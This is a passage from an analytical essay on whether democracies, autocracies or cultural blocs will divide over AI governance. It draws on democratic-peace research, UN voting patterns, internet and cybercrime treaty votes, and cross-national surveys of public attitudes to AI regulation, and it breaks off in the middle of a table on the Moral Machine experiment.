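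Chiba and Gartzke pose the most direct challenge. They suspected that unmeasured factors make countries both democratic and peaceful, so they looked for something that affects conflict only by affecting whether a country is democratic, and chose the fertility rate. When women have fewer children, they have more time for education, paid work and politics, and families and governments can spend more on each child's schooling. Both changes favour democracy. They then used fertility to isolate differences in regime type that the unmeasured factors had not caused.

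They studied neighbouring countries between 1960 and 2010. In an ordinary analysis, a democracy was about half as likely as a non-democracy to start a dispute with a democratic neighbour:

0.133 − 0.802 = −0.669, and e^−0.669 ≈ 0.51

After the correction it was about 1.6 times as likely:

1.200 − 0.727 = 0.473, and e^0.473 ≈ 1.60

The correction works only if fertility affects conflict through regime type alone, which nobody can verify. Countries with many young men may be more aggressive whatever their regime. If so, low fertility would make democracies look more peaceful than democracy had made them, and the true effect of democracy would be even less favourable to peace than the corrected estimate. The estimate would be biased in the other direction only if low fertility made countries more aggressive through something other than regime type.

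Chiba and Gartzke counted all disputes, most of which are minor. Their result weakens the case that democracy prevents minor disputes, which are closer to disagreements over rules than wars are, but it does not explain why democracies so rarely go to war with each other.

### Peace among autocracies

Most studies find fewer disputes between two autocracies than between a democracy and an autocracy. If democracy alone brought peace, the two rates should be the same. Among the studies Gartzke and Weisiger review, D. Scott Bennett found an autocratic peace that was weaker than the democratic one and limited to fully autocratic regimes. Mark Peceny and colleagues found fewer conflicts between autocracies of the same type, such as two military juntas or two single-party states. Karen Petersen classified autocracies differently and found no such effect.

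David Altman and colleagues (2021) found that having similar regimes was not enough for peace, but higher levels of democracy reduced the probability of a dispute. The World's *Checking democratic peace part II* (2021), a summary of their work, suggests that each government may need to understand how the other makes decisions. Strongly democratic pairs were still more peaceful than strongly autocratic ones.

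Autocracies can be at peace without sharing an ideology. Africa has had surprisingly few wars between states, although most of its governments were undemocratic and many borders were arbitrary. Some scholars attribute this to its leaders' insecurity, because a ruler who challenged a border or supported separatists next door could expect the neighbours to do the same.

### As democracies become more common

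Gartzke and Weisiger argue that a shared regime type unites countries only while that type is rare. When democracies are few and autocracies powerful, democracies face a common threat and overlook their differences. As democracy spreads, the threat recedes and their other disagreements become more important.

In an initial computer simulation, each country had an economic position and a label, "democracy" or "autocracy", that had no other meaning. Countries gave the label less weight as more of them shared it. When democracies made up 3 to 46 percent of countries, the historical range, conflict occurred in 0.57 percent of interactions between two democracies, 0.83 percent between two autocracies and 3.7 percent between unlike regimes. The simulation therefore produces a democratic peace without elections, parliaments or liberal norms. These may still matter in reality, but the pattern alone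 does not prove that they do.

In the real data, the increase in the log odds of a dispute for each point of difference in regime scores is

0.255 − 0.513 × (share of countries that are democracies)

When 3 percent of countries were democracies, the effect on the log odds of a dispute was 0.24 per point, or 2.4 over the full 10 points. A full democracy and a full autocracy therefore had about 11 times the odds of a dispute that two full autocracies had. When 46 percent were democracies, the effect was 0.019 per point, and the odds were only 1.2 times as high. The effect would disappear when about half of all countries were democracies.

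Disputes between democracies became more common over the same range, though they remained rare. Gartzke and Weisiger report that the yearly probability for a typical democratic pair almost tripled, to about 0.06 percent, though their published coefficients imply that it roughly doubled. The probability for a democracy and an autocracy fell to about 0.07 percent, so the two kinds of pair hardly differed.

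Dafoe, Oneal and Russett reject this conclusion in *The Democratic Peace*. Using corrected data and tests, they found that democratic pairs became more peaceful as democracy spread after 1816. In one of Gartzke and Weisiger's own checks, which controlled for trade and was therefore limited to 1950–2000, the change in the effect of regime difference was no longer statistically significant. Their theory is plausible, but the evidence for it comes largely from comparing the age of empires with the late twentieth century, and much else changed between those periods.

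### Culture and the choice of allies

Culture seems to influence which states become allies. Lai and Reiter (2000), in *Democracy, Political Similarity, and International Alliances, 1816-1992*, found that common culture, distance and threats affected alliances, but trade did not. States with similar regimes were more likely to ally after 1945, but two democracies were no more likely to ally than two autocracies. *Same Difference*, a University of California thesis, finds qualified support for the idea that religious similarity affects which allies states choose, and argues that it matters most for states with a clear religious identity. Russett and colleagues had also found that civilization helped predict alliances.

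*Do birds of a feather deter better* reports that culturally similar allies are better deterrents than dissimilar ones. This held both among democracies, as in NATO, and among autocracies, as in the Arab League and the Gulf Cooperation Council. The benefit was greatest for potential targets that were not democracies. Cultural similarity therefore seems to help allies cooperate whatever their form of government, which a purely ideological theory would not predict.

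States often form alliances because they expect to be attacked. Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?*, argues that earlier studies ignored this. A government facing a dangerous neighbour is more likely both to seek allies and to have a dispute, partly for reasons that researchers cannot measure, such as the neighbour's intentions. When Campbell modelled alliance formation and disputes together, defensive alliances neither deterred aggression nor provoked it.

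Campbell's result is about defensive alliances in general, so some may still deter better than others. But the cultural comparison may have a similar problem. A state in serious danger may accept any ally it can get, while a safer one can wait for a partner with a similar culture. Alliances between culturally similar states would then appear to deter better because their members were already in less danger.

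### What a control for alliances can hide

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 1,000 pairs of culturally similar countries and 1,000 pairs of culturally different ones. Sixty percent of the similar pairs are allies, compared with 20 percent of the different pairs. Allied pairs have a dispute in 1 percent of years and non-allied pairs in 3 percent, whatever their cultures.

| Pairs | Allied | Not allied | Disputes between allies | Other disputes | All disputes in a year |
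|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 similar | 600 | 400 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 1,000 different | 200 | 800 | 2 | 24 | 26 |

Culturally similar pairs of countries have 18 disputes a year, about 31 percent fewer than the 26 for culturally different pairs. Controlling for alliances removes this difference. Allied pairs have disputes in 1 percent of years and unallied pairs in 3 percent, whether or not the two countries are culturally similar.

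Which result is right depends on whether similar cultures lead countries to ally or alliances make their cultures more similar, and the numbers are the same in both cases. In the first case, cultural similarity reduces disputes through alliances, and the 31 percent is its true effect. In the second, culture has no effect on disputes in this example, and controlling for alliances gives the right answer. Chiba and Gartzke describe the same problem in research on democracy, where scholars disagree about whether similar foreign policy preferences lead to similar regimes or result from them.

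Controlling for alliances can also introduce bias. Countries with little in common may ally mainly when they face a serious common enemy, which also gives them a strong reason not to quarrel. If so, a comparison limited to allies contrasts friendly countries with similar cultures with very different countries that allied because of a shared threat. The second group will look unusually peaceful, and cultural similarity will seem to matter less than it does.

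In practice, the control probably hides only a small part of culture's effect on disputes between allies. Gartzke and Gleditsch found an odds ratio of 0.85 for alliances. If the example used that figure, unallied pairs would still have disputes in 3 percent of years, and allied pairs in about 2.55 percent. Similar pairs would then have about 27.3 disputes a year and different pairs 29.1, a difference of 6 percent. Gartzke and Weisiger found no significant effect of alliances.

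Alliances also deter outsiders, but the usual control records only whether two states are allied with each other. If NATO membership prevents a Russian attack on Estonia, the control still records Estonia and Russia as non-allies. A study that compares only the cultures of the two opponents will therefore miss this deterrent effect, even if it includes the control.

### Trade

Trade should discourage conflict because both sides would lose business, but perhaps only where someone can hold the government responsible for the loss. *Trade and War, Revisited* (Ito, 2025) tests this on disputes between 1976 and 2014. It compares each pair of countries with itself in other years, so lasting features such as distance or a common language cannot explain the results. It also controls for anything that affected all of one country's relations in a given year.

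Between democracies, a doubling of trade went with a yearly dispute risk about 0.034 percentage points lower (0.000493 × the natural logarithm of 2), though Ito gives 0.05. That is about three fewer disputes in every 10,000 pair-years, compared with an average risk of 0.44 percent, or 44 in 10,000. Trade had no significant effect between two autocracies, and its effect between a democracy and an autocracy was about a quarter as large as between two democracies.

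Ito suggests that voters, consumers and companies can punish an elected government for fighting an important trading partner, while autocratic rulers have less to fear. The direction of causation is uncertain, since governments and companies may trade less with a country when they expect trouble. Ito tried to correct for this with a method from an earlier study, but abandoned it because it no longer worked after he fixed errors in that study's data. He used trade from earlier years instead, which helps only if nobody expected the dispute.

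Philippe Martin and colleagues found in 2008 that two countries were less likely to fight the more they traded with each other, but more likely to fight the more they traded with everyone else, because they could replace a lost trading partner. In Ito's data, which run to 2014, this result appears only when trade and disputes are measured in the same year. If this result is correct, governments' current efforts to depend less on their rivals could remove one reason for restraint.

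### A democratic bloc facing an autocratic one

This evidence supports the idea of ideological blocs better than the evidence on civilizations supports Huntington's theory. Pairs of countries with different types of regime have had more disputes than pairs with similar regimes, and trade restrains them less. But countries can avoid fighting each other without acting together. Yugoslavia and China broke with Moscow although all three governments were communist, and the United States fought fascism alongside the Soviet Union.

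Blocs also have to hold together on many questions, and some evidence from negotiations over rules suggests that they don't always do so. Gartzke and Weisiger cite studies of the Doha Round of world trade talks, in which countries divided by region and level of development rather than by regime type. Trade rules affect poor and rich countries differently, whatever their form of government, and the same may be true of AI rules.

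Democracies may also have less reason to stay together now that there are so many. By the measure Ito uses, about 65 percent of countries have been democratic since 2010, and about 25 percent authoritarian. Gartzke and Weisiger (2012), in *Fading Friendships*, found that democracies ally eagerly when they are scarce, but that their incentives to stay allied weaken as democracy spreads.

The balance of power may matter as much as the number of democracies. In another version of their dispute model, Gartzke and Weisiger replaced the share of countries that are democracies with democracies' share of the world's military and industrial capabilities. The effect of each point of regime difference is then 0.295 − 0.399 × (that share). If the share fell from 60 to 40 percent, the odds of a dispute between a full democracy and a full autocracy would rise from 1.7 to 3.9 times the odds between two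 full autocracies. If the theory holds, a democratic bloc is most likely to form when autocracies are gaining power, as American officials fear China is doing in AI. Its members would be responding to a shift in capability as well as to a difference in values.

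## UN voting and internet rules before AI

Since the Cold War, governments' disagreements over rules have followed mainly their attitudes to the United States and their wealth, and seldom civilization. Two attempts to write rules for the internet also show how quickly the sides can change. In 2012 South Korea signed a telecommunications treaty that the United States rejected, while India declined to join China and Russia in signing it. In 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to begin work on a cybercrime treaty. It adopted the finished text five years later without a vote, and nearly half of the states that had voted against starting work have since signed the treaty.

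### How UN votes become a scale

The simplest way to compare two governments is to count how often they vote alike, but the result depends on what the Assembly votes on. Suppose two states agree on every resolution about nuclear weapons and disagree on every one about the Middle East. In a year with ten votes on each subject, they agree half the time. If the next year has five votes on nuclear weapons and fifteen on the Middle East, their agreement falls to 25 percent, although neither state has changed its position.

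Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, dealt with this by estimating each state's position on a single line, called its ideal point, from 1946 to 2012. In simplified form, their model is

support for a resolution = β × (state's position) + random error

A state votes yes if its support is above an upper threshold, votes no if it is below a lower one, and abstains in between. β is positive if states close to the United States tend to favour the resolution and negative if they tend to oppose it. It is near zero if the resolution divides states on some other ground. For an invented resolution with β = 1, thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5, and errors that follow a standard normal distribution, the probabilities are:

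| State's position | Yes | Abstain | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (close to the US) | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| 0 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| −1 (far from the US) | 7% | 24% | 69% |

The model estimates the state positions that best explain thousands of votes. The Assembly votes on some nearly identical texts year after year, so a state that changes its vote on one of them has probably changed its position.

Bailey and colleagues interpret the line as a state's position toward the "US-led liberal order". It therefore measures what governments do, not what their populations value, and it does not explain why a government takes its position. A single line may also miss a division between civilizations if that division lies along another dimension. In *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, Bailey and Voeten (2018) pointed out that such models had been limited to one dimension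 and examined whether there was a second.

Recorded votes are also a selective sample. The Assembly adopts many resolutions without a vote, so the record mostly covers questions on which some state wanted to show disagreement. Some of the poorest states lose their vote because they have not paid their dues, and other states stay away on purpose. Most studies leave out these absences.

### Civilization, wealth or regime type

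*The new politics of voting alignments in the United Nations General Assembly* (Kim and Russett, 1996) compares three sessions after the Cold War with earlier ones. Most of Eastern Europe had begun to vote with Western Europe instead of against it, and issues that divide rich countries from poor ones had become more prominent. Eastern Europe's votes shifted within a few years, while its governments changed but its civilizations stayed the same. Huntington could explain the shift in Catholic countries such as Poland as a return to the West, where he thought they belonged, but that would not explain the shift in Orthodox countries that moved in the same direction.

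In 2000 the political scientist Erik Voeten found that the old division between the Soviet camp and the United States and its allies was still visible in UN votes after the Soviet Union had gone. The sociologist Paulette Lloyd later tested Huntington's thesis by mapping which countries vote together, and found that they divided between North and South rather than by civilization. Lloyd attributed this division to economic differences, which led to different levels of support for human rights. If that is right, some of the apparent value divide at the UN comes from differences in wealth.

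The overall pattern of UN votes did not follow Huntington's civilizations, either during the Cold War or after it. His thesis gets some support from the period between 1979 and 1996, when China and other Confucian states, and to some extent Islamic ones, moved to the opposite pole from the Western allies. D'Amato and Russo's finding that countries with similar folktales vote more alike is evidence that culture has some influence, though not through Huntington's categories.

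More recent studies differ on how much regime type matters. The Group of 77 (G77), a coalition of developing countries, has 134 of the UN's 193 members and could carry any ordinary vote if they all voted together. Lees (2023), in *The endurance of the G77 in international relations*, studied the group's votes from 1970 to 2015 and disputes the common view that its members oppose the US-led order because they are undemocratic, giving more weight to an ideology that the countries of the South share. Wheeler (2021), in *Aid, Arms or Autocrats*, a paper in a student journal, used ideal points to explain why the group so often fails to coordinate, and found that members' positions depend mainly on how democratic they are and how well they respect human rights.

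These findings are compatible. A shared ideology may explain why developing countries as a group stand apart from the United States, while regime type explains which of them stand closer to it. But Wheeler's result may partly reflect which votes the measure includes. The Assembly regularly votes on the human rights records of particular governments, such as Iran's, and an autocracy that votes to protect itself or its peers will move away from the United States on the scale for that reason alone.

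### The telecommunications treaty of 2012

In December 2012 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, held a conference in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on how networks in different countries connect and exchange traffic. According to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries*, delegates came from 151 states, and 89 states signed the revised treaty on the last day. The chairman, Mohamed al-Ghanim, put the number that did not sign at 55, which leaves seven delegations unaccounted for. Khalil (2012) quotes him asking the 55 to reconsider, including those that still needed to "hold consultations", so not all of them had rejected the treaty.

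The United States objected in principle to governments setting internet policy among themselves. Its delegation, quoted by Converge Digest, wanted citizens, companies and civil society to take part. DW's *New telecom rules worry US* (2012) reports that the refusing countries also thought the new rules would encourage censorship. They worried about provisions such as an article on "unsolicited bulk electronic communications", or spam, because a government has to inspect the content of messages to filter spam. The final text states that the treaty does not cover content, but this did not reassure the United States, which suggests that it distrusted how other governments would use the rules more than it disliked the wording.

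One dispute appeared to be about values. All the delegations agreed to a sentence committing them to respect human rights, but some then wanted to add that states have a right of access to telecommunication services. Others objected that "human rights are for individuals, not for States", and the conference voted for the addition. This disagreement resembles the difference over the individual and the state that Huntington thought fundamental. But a government that fears sanctions would also find a right of access useful, whatever its culture.

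The two sides also had different commercial interests. Countries still building their networks wanted a say over prices and quality, while countries whose companies already dominated the internet had little to gain from new rules. The ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, claimed that the signatories represented "the great majority of the world's unconnected people". CircleID (2012) noted that the countries that declined to sign carried most of the internet's traffic. Some governments had wanted detailed provisions on the commercial terms for exchanging traffic, which one opponent said would distort the market. The conference moved that subject into a separate resolution that only invites states to cooperate.

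The ITU list of signatories includes China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, but also the democracies of Brazil, Argentina, Indonesia, Ghana and Jamaica. South Korea signed despite its alliance with the United States. Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* reports that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Sri Lanka signed, while Australia and India refused. Japan did not sign either. Belarus and Armenia, which Huntington classes as Orthodox and which have a defence treaty with Russia, are also missing from the list.

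LIRNEasia (2012), a research organisation in Sri Lanka, lists the twelve delegations that followed the United States in warning that they could not sign. Six were European, and the others included Kenya, Costa Rica, Qatar and Egypt, although Egypt did sign in the end.

Regime type and alliances explain the refusals fairly well, since the core of the group that refused was the United States, most of Europe, Japan and Australia. They explain the signatures less well. South Korea signed, as did China, Singapore and Vietnam. A Huntingtonian might see this as Sinic solidarity, but that solidarity did not last.

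### The 2019 vote on a cybercrime treaty

The main international agreement on cybercrime was the Budapest Convention of 2001, which the Council of Europe had drawn up and which countries elsewhere could join. In 2017 Russia proposed a draft that, according to Digital Watch's *UN Committee passes the resolution towards developing an international convention against cybercrime*, was meant to suppress or replace it. The proposal came to several votes:

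| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, November 2018, on an earlier Russian resolution | 85 | 55 | 29 |
| Committee, November 2019, on starting work on a treaty | 88 | 58 | 34 |
| General Assembly, 27 December 2019, on the same text | 79 | 60 | 33 |

Before the first of these votes, researchers at the American think tank New America had classified countries by whether they favoured an open internet or one controlled by each state. *Breaking Down the Vote on Russia's New Cybercrime Resolution at the UN* (New America, 2018) reports that every country in the open group voted no and nearly every country in the other group voted yes. The classification predicted the vote in advance, and theories of culture and interest rarely yield such predictions. The prediction is modest, however, because it infers one internet policy from others and does not explain why governments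 had those policies.

The roll call on the UN General Assembly resolution *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019) allows a direct comparison of the explanations. Twenty-one states did not vote.

| Group | For | Against | Abstaining | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO (29 members at the time) | 0 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| Russia and its five treaty allies | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
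| Mainly Orthodox countries in Europe and the Caucasus (13) | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Arab League members with a UN vote (21) | 14 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking Latin America (19) | 3 | 6 | 10 | 0 |

Alliances fit the voting pattern best. Every NATO member voted against the resolution except Turkey, which abstained. Among US allies outside NATO, Japan, South Korea and Australia also voted against it, but the Philippines abstained and Thailand voted in favour.

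Huntington's civilizations match the votes least well among the Orthodox countries, which he expected Russia to lead as their core state. Only Belarus, Serbia and Armenia voted with Russia. Greece, Bulgaria, Romania, Cyprus, Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia, Montenegro and North Macedonia voted against it, and all nine belonged to the EU or NATO or hoped to join one of them. South Korea, which Huntington placed in the same civilization as China, voted against China.

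The Arab countries voted much more alike, and none voted against. But most of them were also autocracies, so either culture or regime type could explain their agreement. Tunisia, then the most democratic of them, abstained. Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Morocco, which have close military ties with the United States, also abstained. Qatar and Kuwait have such ties too, but voted in favour.

Regime type explains the votes against Russia's treaty proposal better than the votes for it. Almost all the opponents held competitive elections, and the three Latin American countries in favour were Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. But many democracies did not oppose the proposal. India, Indonesia, South Africa, Botswana, Jamaica and Mongolia voted for it, and Brazil, Argentina and Mexico abstained.

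Existing commitments account for some of the remaining differences. The American delegate, quoted by Udayavani, an Indian newspaper, argued that states did not agree on the need for a new treaty and that drafting one would stifle efforts against cybercrime. The EU and the United States wanted to keep the work in an existing UN expert group. Countries that had already adapted their laws to the Budapest Convention had a practical reason to oppose a new treaty, but its parties still split. Several, including Chile, Japan, Tonga and Cabo Verde, voted against a rival treaty, while Ghana, Morocco and the Philippines abstained and Senegal and Sri Lanka voted in favour.

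Bolivia shows how fast a country's position can change. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the UN General Assembly vote* (2019) lists Bolivia among the resolution's 47 sponsors, but Bolivia abstained in December. Its left-wing president, Evo Morales, had resigned in November, and a right-wing government had taken over. A country's civilization and its people's values don't change that much in a month. In rich democracies, too, left-wing governments have tended to vote with the United States less often than right-wing ones.

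Angola, Benin and Congo also sponsored the resolution but did not vote. Absences probably explain much of the drop in its winning margin, from 30 votes in committee to 19 in the Assembly, where eight fewer states took part.

### From a split vote to a shared treaty

In May 2021 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted the terms for negotiating a cybercrime treaty. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Outlining Terms for Negotiating Cybercrime Treaty* reports that the Assembly first accepted three amendments on transparency and inclusion, two of them after recorded votes of 88 to 42 and 82 to 33. On 24 December 2024 the Assembly adopted the finished treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, without a vote.

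Adoption without a vote means only that no government insisted on recording its opposition, so the signatures are a better test of support. According to the United Nations, 71 states and the European Union signed at the opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network based in Geneva, observed that allies of Russia and China signed alongside their adversaries, as did ten Latin American countries from across the political spectrum. By late September 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* listed 95 signatories. Comparing them with the 2019 roll call gives this result:

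| Vote in December 2019 | States | Signed by late September 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 79 | 44 | 56% |
| Against | 60 | 28 | 47% |
| Abstained | 33 | 16 | 48% |
| Did not vote | 21 | 5 | 24% |

(The other two signatories are the EU and Palestine, which had no vote.)

The odds of having signed the treaty were 1.44 times as high for states that had voted to start it as for states that had voted against, but with so few states, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. A government's vote on starting the treaty is therefore a poor guide to whether it signed the final text.

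The Western countries that had been united in 2019 divided over whether to sign. By then 18 of the EU's 27 members had signed, including France, Germany, Spain and Poland, and so had Britain, Canada and Australia. Italy, Denmark, Finland and Hungary had not, nor had Japan, South Korea or the United States. NATO had grown to 32 members, of which 21 had signed. The usual explanations don't account for this split, since the countries on both sides are democracies and allies.

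The choice had probably changed. In 2019 opponents could still hope to prevent a new treaty, but once negotiations had begun, staying away would have left the text to Russia and its supporters. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, recalls that Russia's first proposals alarmed civil society groups and large technology companies. A treaty that helps police obtain electronic evidence from abroad is also useful to governments of every kind. Meanwhile, the Budapest Convention kept gaining members and had 82 parties in June 2026 (Council of Europe, *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime*, 2026). Recent members include Cameroon and Rwanda, which had voted for the Russian resolution, and Benin, which had sponsored it. Rwanda has also signed the UN treaty, so it did not see the two as alternatives.

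Several countries took a different side from one internet question to the next:

| Country | Dubai treaty, 2012 | Cybercrime vote, 2019 | Cybercrime treaty, by late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Declined | Against | Not signed |
| Canada | Declined | Against | Signed |
| South Korea | Signed | Against | Not signed |
| Brazil | Signed | Abstained | Signed |
| India | Declined | For | Signed |
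| Belarus | Did not sign | For | Signed |
| Russia and China | Signed | For | Signed |

The 42 countries from Afghanistan to Jordan on the ITU's French list of those that signed the 2012 Dubai treaty did not vote as a bloc on Russia's cybercrime resolution in 2019. Of these, 19 voted for it, 13 abstained, 4 voted against and 6 did not vote. India's record fits its reputation for avoiding fixed partners. It refused to sign the 2012 treaty, which Russia and China signed, but it sponsored Russia's resolution in 2019 and then signed the cybercrime treaty only in September 2026.

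Signing is a weak commitment, because the treaty takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime expected those ratifications to come quickly. By 4 December 2026, when Propp counted 96 signatories, only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified. All three are autocracies that had supported the resolution in 2019, and all three refused to be bound by the clause that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice.

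Qatar, the first to ratify, also excluded three articles because they contradicted Islamic law and the country's "social and cultural values". The articles cover child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children, and intimate images shared without consent. This is the most explicit appeal to culture in either case, but it affected only which parts of the treaty Qatar accepted.

The older disagreement over who should govern the internet has continued in talks on the UN Cybercrime Convention's procedures. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that negotiators failed in January 2026 to agree on rules for the conference that will oversee the treaty. Governments differed over how long outside groups may keep observer status, when they may speak, and whether they may mention the situation in particular countries. A similar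 dispute arose in Dubai, where the United States refused to leave internet policy to governments alone. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol, which Propp sees as another opportunity for Russia to seek control over information.

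## Surveys and ethics documents on what people want from AI

Surveys measure what people want from AI, whereas votes and signatures on internet governance show only what governments did. Populations differ a good deal in how hopeful they are about AI, but they agree more on how to govern it. Where they want different things, regime type, wealth and a country's strength in AI fit the pattern about as well as culture does. Governments also don't reliably do what their publics prefer. For example, Americans and Germans give similar answers to the same questions about AI rules, but the United States and the EU have taken very different approaches.

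### Optimism and trust

In 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed people in 32 countries and found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. On average, 51 percent were excited by products and services that use AI. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) puts the British figure at 29 percent and groups Britain with the other anxious English-speaking countries: the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand.

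The optimistic countries look much less like a cultural group than the six nervous ones, which share a language. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. It also reports that more than 80 percent of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Malaysia and Indonesia are mainly Muslim, Thailand is mainly Buddhist, and most Singaporeans are ethnic Chinese, so Huntington would not have put them together.

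Excitement also changes too quickly to be a deep cultural trait. In Britain it fell by eight percentage points in one year. Ipsos suggests that AI may have disappointed people there, since only 35 percent of Britons felt it had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, compared with 54 percent across the 32 countries.

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries from the spring of 2025. Across these countries, a median of 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16 percent were more excited than concerned, and 42 percent were equally concerned and excited. A median of 55 percent trusted their own country to regulate AI, and in India 89 percent did. A median of 53 percent trusted the EU to regulate AI, 37 percent trusted the United States,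 and 27 percent trusted China. In countries outside the EU, 48 percent trusted the EU.

People's optimism about AI and trust in government don't show which rules they want. Someone may trust a government because it promises strict rules, or because it promises to leave companies alone. India had the highest trust in Pew's survey, but in a later survey of seven countries, Indians agreed least that AI requires regulation. The Chinese were the most optimistic about AI in the later survey, yet they supported regulating it as strongly as the British did.

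### The same choices in seven countries

The later survey, in Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), offered the same choices to people under very different governments. In December 2025 the two political scientists surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed for people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

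Because the features were random, the effect of each one is the difference it made to how often people chose a proposal. In Germany, for example, people were 21 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. The table gives all the effects in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the opposite, and an asterisk marks effects that are not significant at the 5 percent level.

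| Country | Regime type | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Liberal democracy | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | Liberal democracy | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | Liberal democracy | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | Liberal democracy | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | Electoral democracy | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
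| China | Closed autocracy | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

People did not prefer innovation to safety in any of the seven countries, but the strength of their preference for safety varied widely. It was stronger in every democracy than in any autocracy. The three Western countries ranked highest, as a theory of civilizations would predict, but South Africa was close behind the United States. Ranking the countries by wealth gives nearly the same order. Seven countries are too few to separate these explanations, and the match with regime type depends on a classification that counts India as an autocracy, although it holds competitive elections.

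The countries group differently on the other two questions. The Germans, British and Chinese preferred governments to firms, while the Germans, British and Indians preferred international rules. China and the United States were the only countries where people did not favour international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg link this to the two countries' lead in AI, which would make it an effect of capability. Only the German and British publics resemble a bloc, since they gave similar answers to all three questions.

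The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5.0 points across all countries, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. People therefore seem to want international rules most where one country's choices endanger others. But Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for warfare as well.

Two people who care equally about safety and growth may still differ in how strongly they prefer safety, because one expects AI to do less harm. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable leaned more towards safety, while being on the left or the right made little difference. Chinese respondents were the most inclined to see AI as an opportunity. If this explains the difference between the Chinese and British publics, a serious accident could bring them closer together without changing what they value.

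### How much people within a country differ

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The national averages range only from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, while answers within each country are widely spread. Their figures allow a rough comparison:

variance between the national averages ≈ 0.07

average variance within countries ≈ 2.57

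0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 2.57) ≈ 0.03

Only about 3 percent of the variation in answers is between countries, so nationality is a poor predictor of a person's answer. However, careless responses inflate the variation within countries, and such a general question doesn't capture the harder trade-offs. When people choose between safety and innovation, Britain and China differ by 21 points. By comparison, the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. People with all three also leaned more towards government rules. Most officials who negotiate AI rules belong to this group, so their views may differ from those of their own publics more than national averages suggest.

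Trust in government to regulate AI also differs by party. In Pew's survey, as the South African news site IT-Online reports, 54 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the US government to regulate AI, compared with 36 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. A Republican was president at the time, which probably explains part of the gap. In Europe, supporters of right-wing populist parties trusted the United States more, and the EU less, than other people in their countries did.

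### How comparable the answers are

Lundgren and Tallberg used professional translators for their questionnaire, but even a good translation can change which answer people choose. For example, the usual Chinese and German words for "safety" also mean "security", which may remind people of the police or the army.

The samples came from online panels, which reach few people with little education. To correct for this, the survey company gave some respondents in India, South Africa and Britain more than 16 times the average weight, but no one in China much more than twice the average. A few people therefore have a large influence on the Indian results. More than half of the Indian respondents also failed a test of whether they were reading the questions, compared with 31 percent in China. Random answers push every effect towards zero, so Indians may care more about safety than the table suggests.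 However, dropping inattentive respondents changed the overall results little.

Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, probably because they use rating scales differently. Questions that make people choose between two proposals avoid that problem, but censorship can still affect the answers. People can prefer safety to innovation without criticizing the government. But they may feel safer choosing government control and national rules, which match official policy, and censored media may have given them little reason to prefer the alternatives. China's results on those two questions are therefore harder to interpret than its result on safety.

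### The Moral Machine

The best-known evidence of a cultural divide over AI comes from an older study of a much narrower question, whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a website opened in 2016 to collect almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors chose between two outcomes in each scenario, and the scenarios varied nine factors, including the number, age, sex and social status of the victims and whether they were crossing the road legally.

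Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones. Awad and colleagues then took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar preferences:

| Cluster | Main members | How it differed from the others |
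|---|---|---|
| Western | North America; Protestant, Catholic and Orthodox Europe | No single distinguishing preference |
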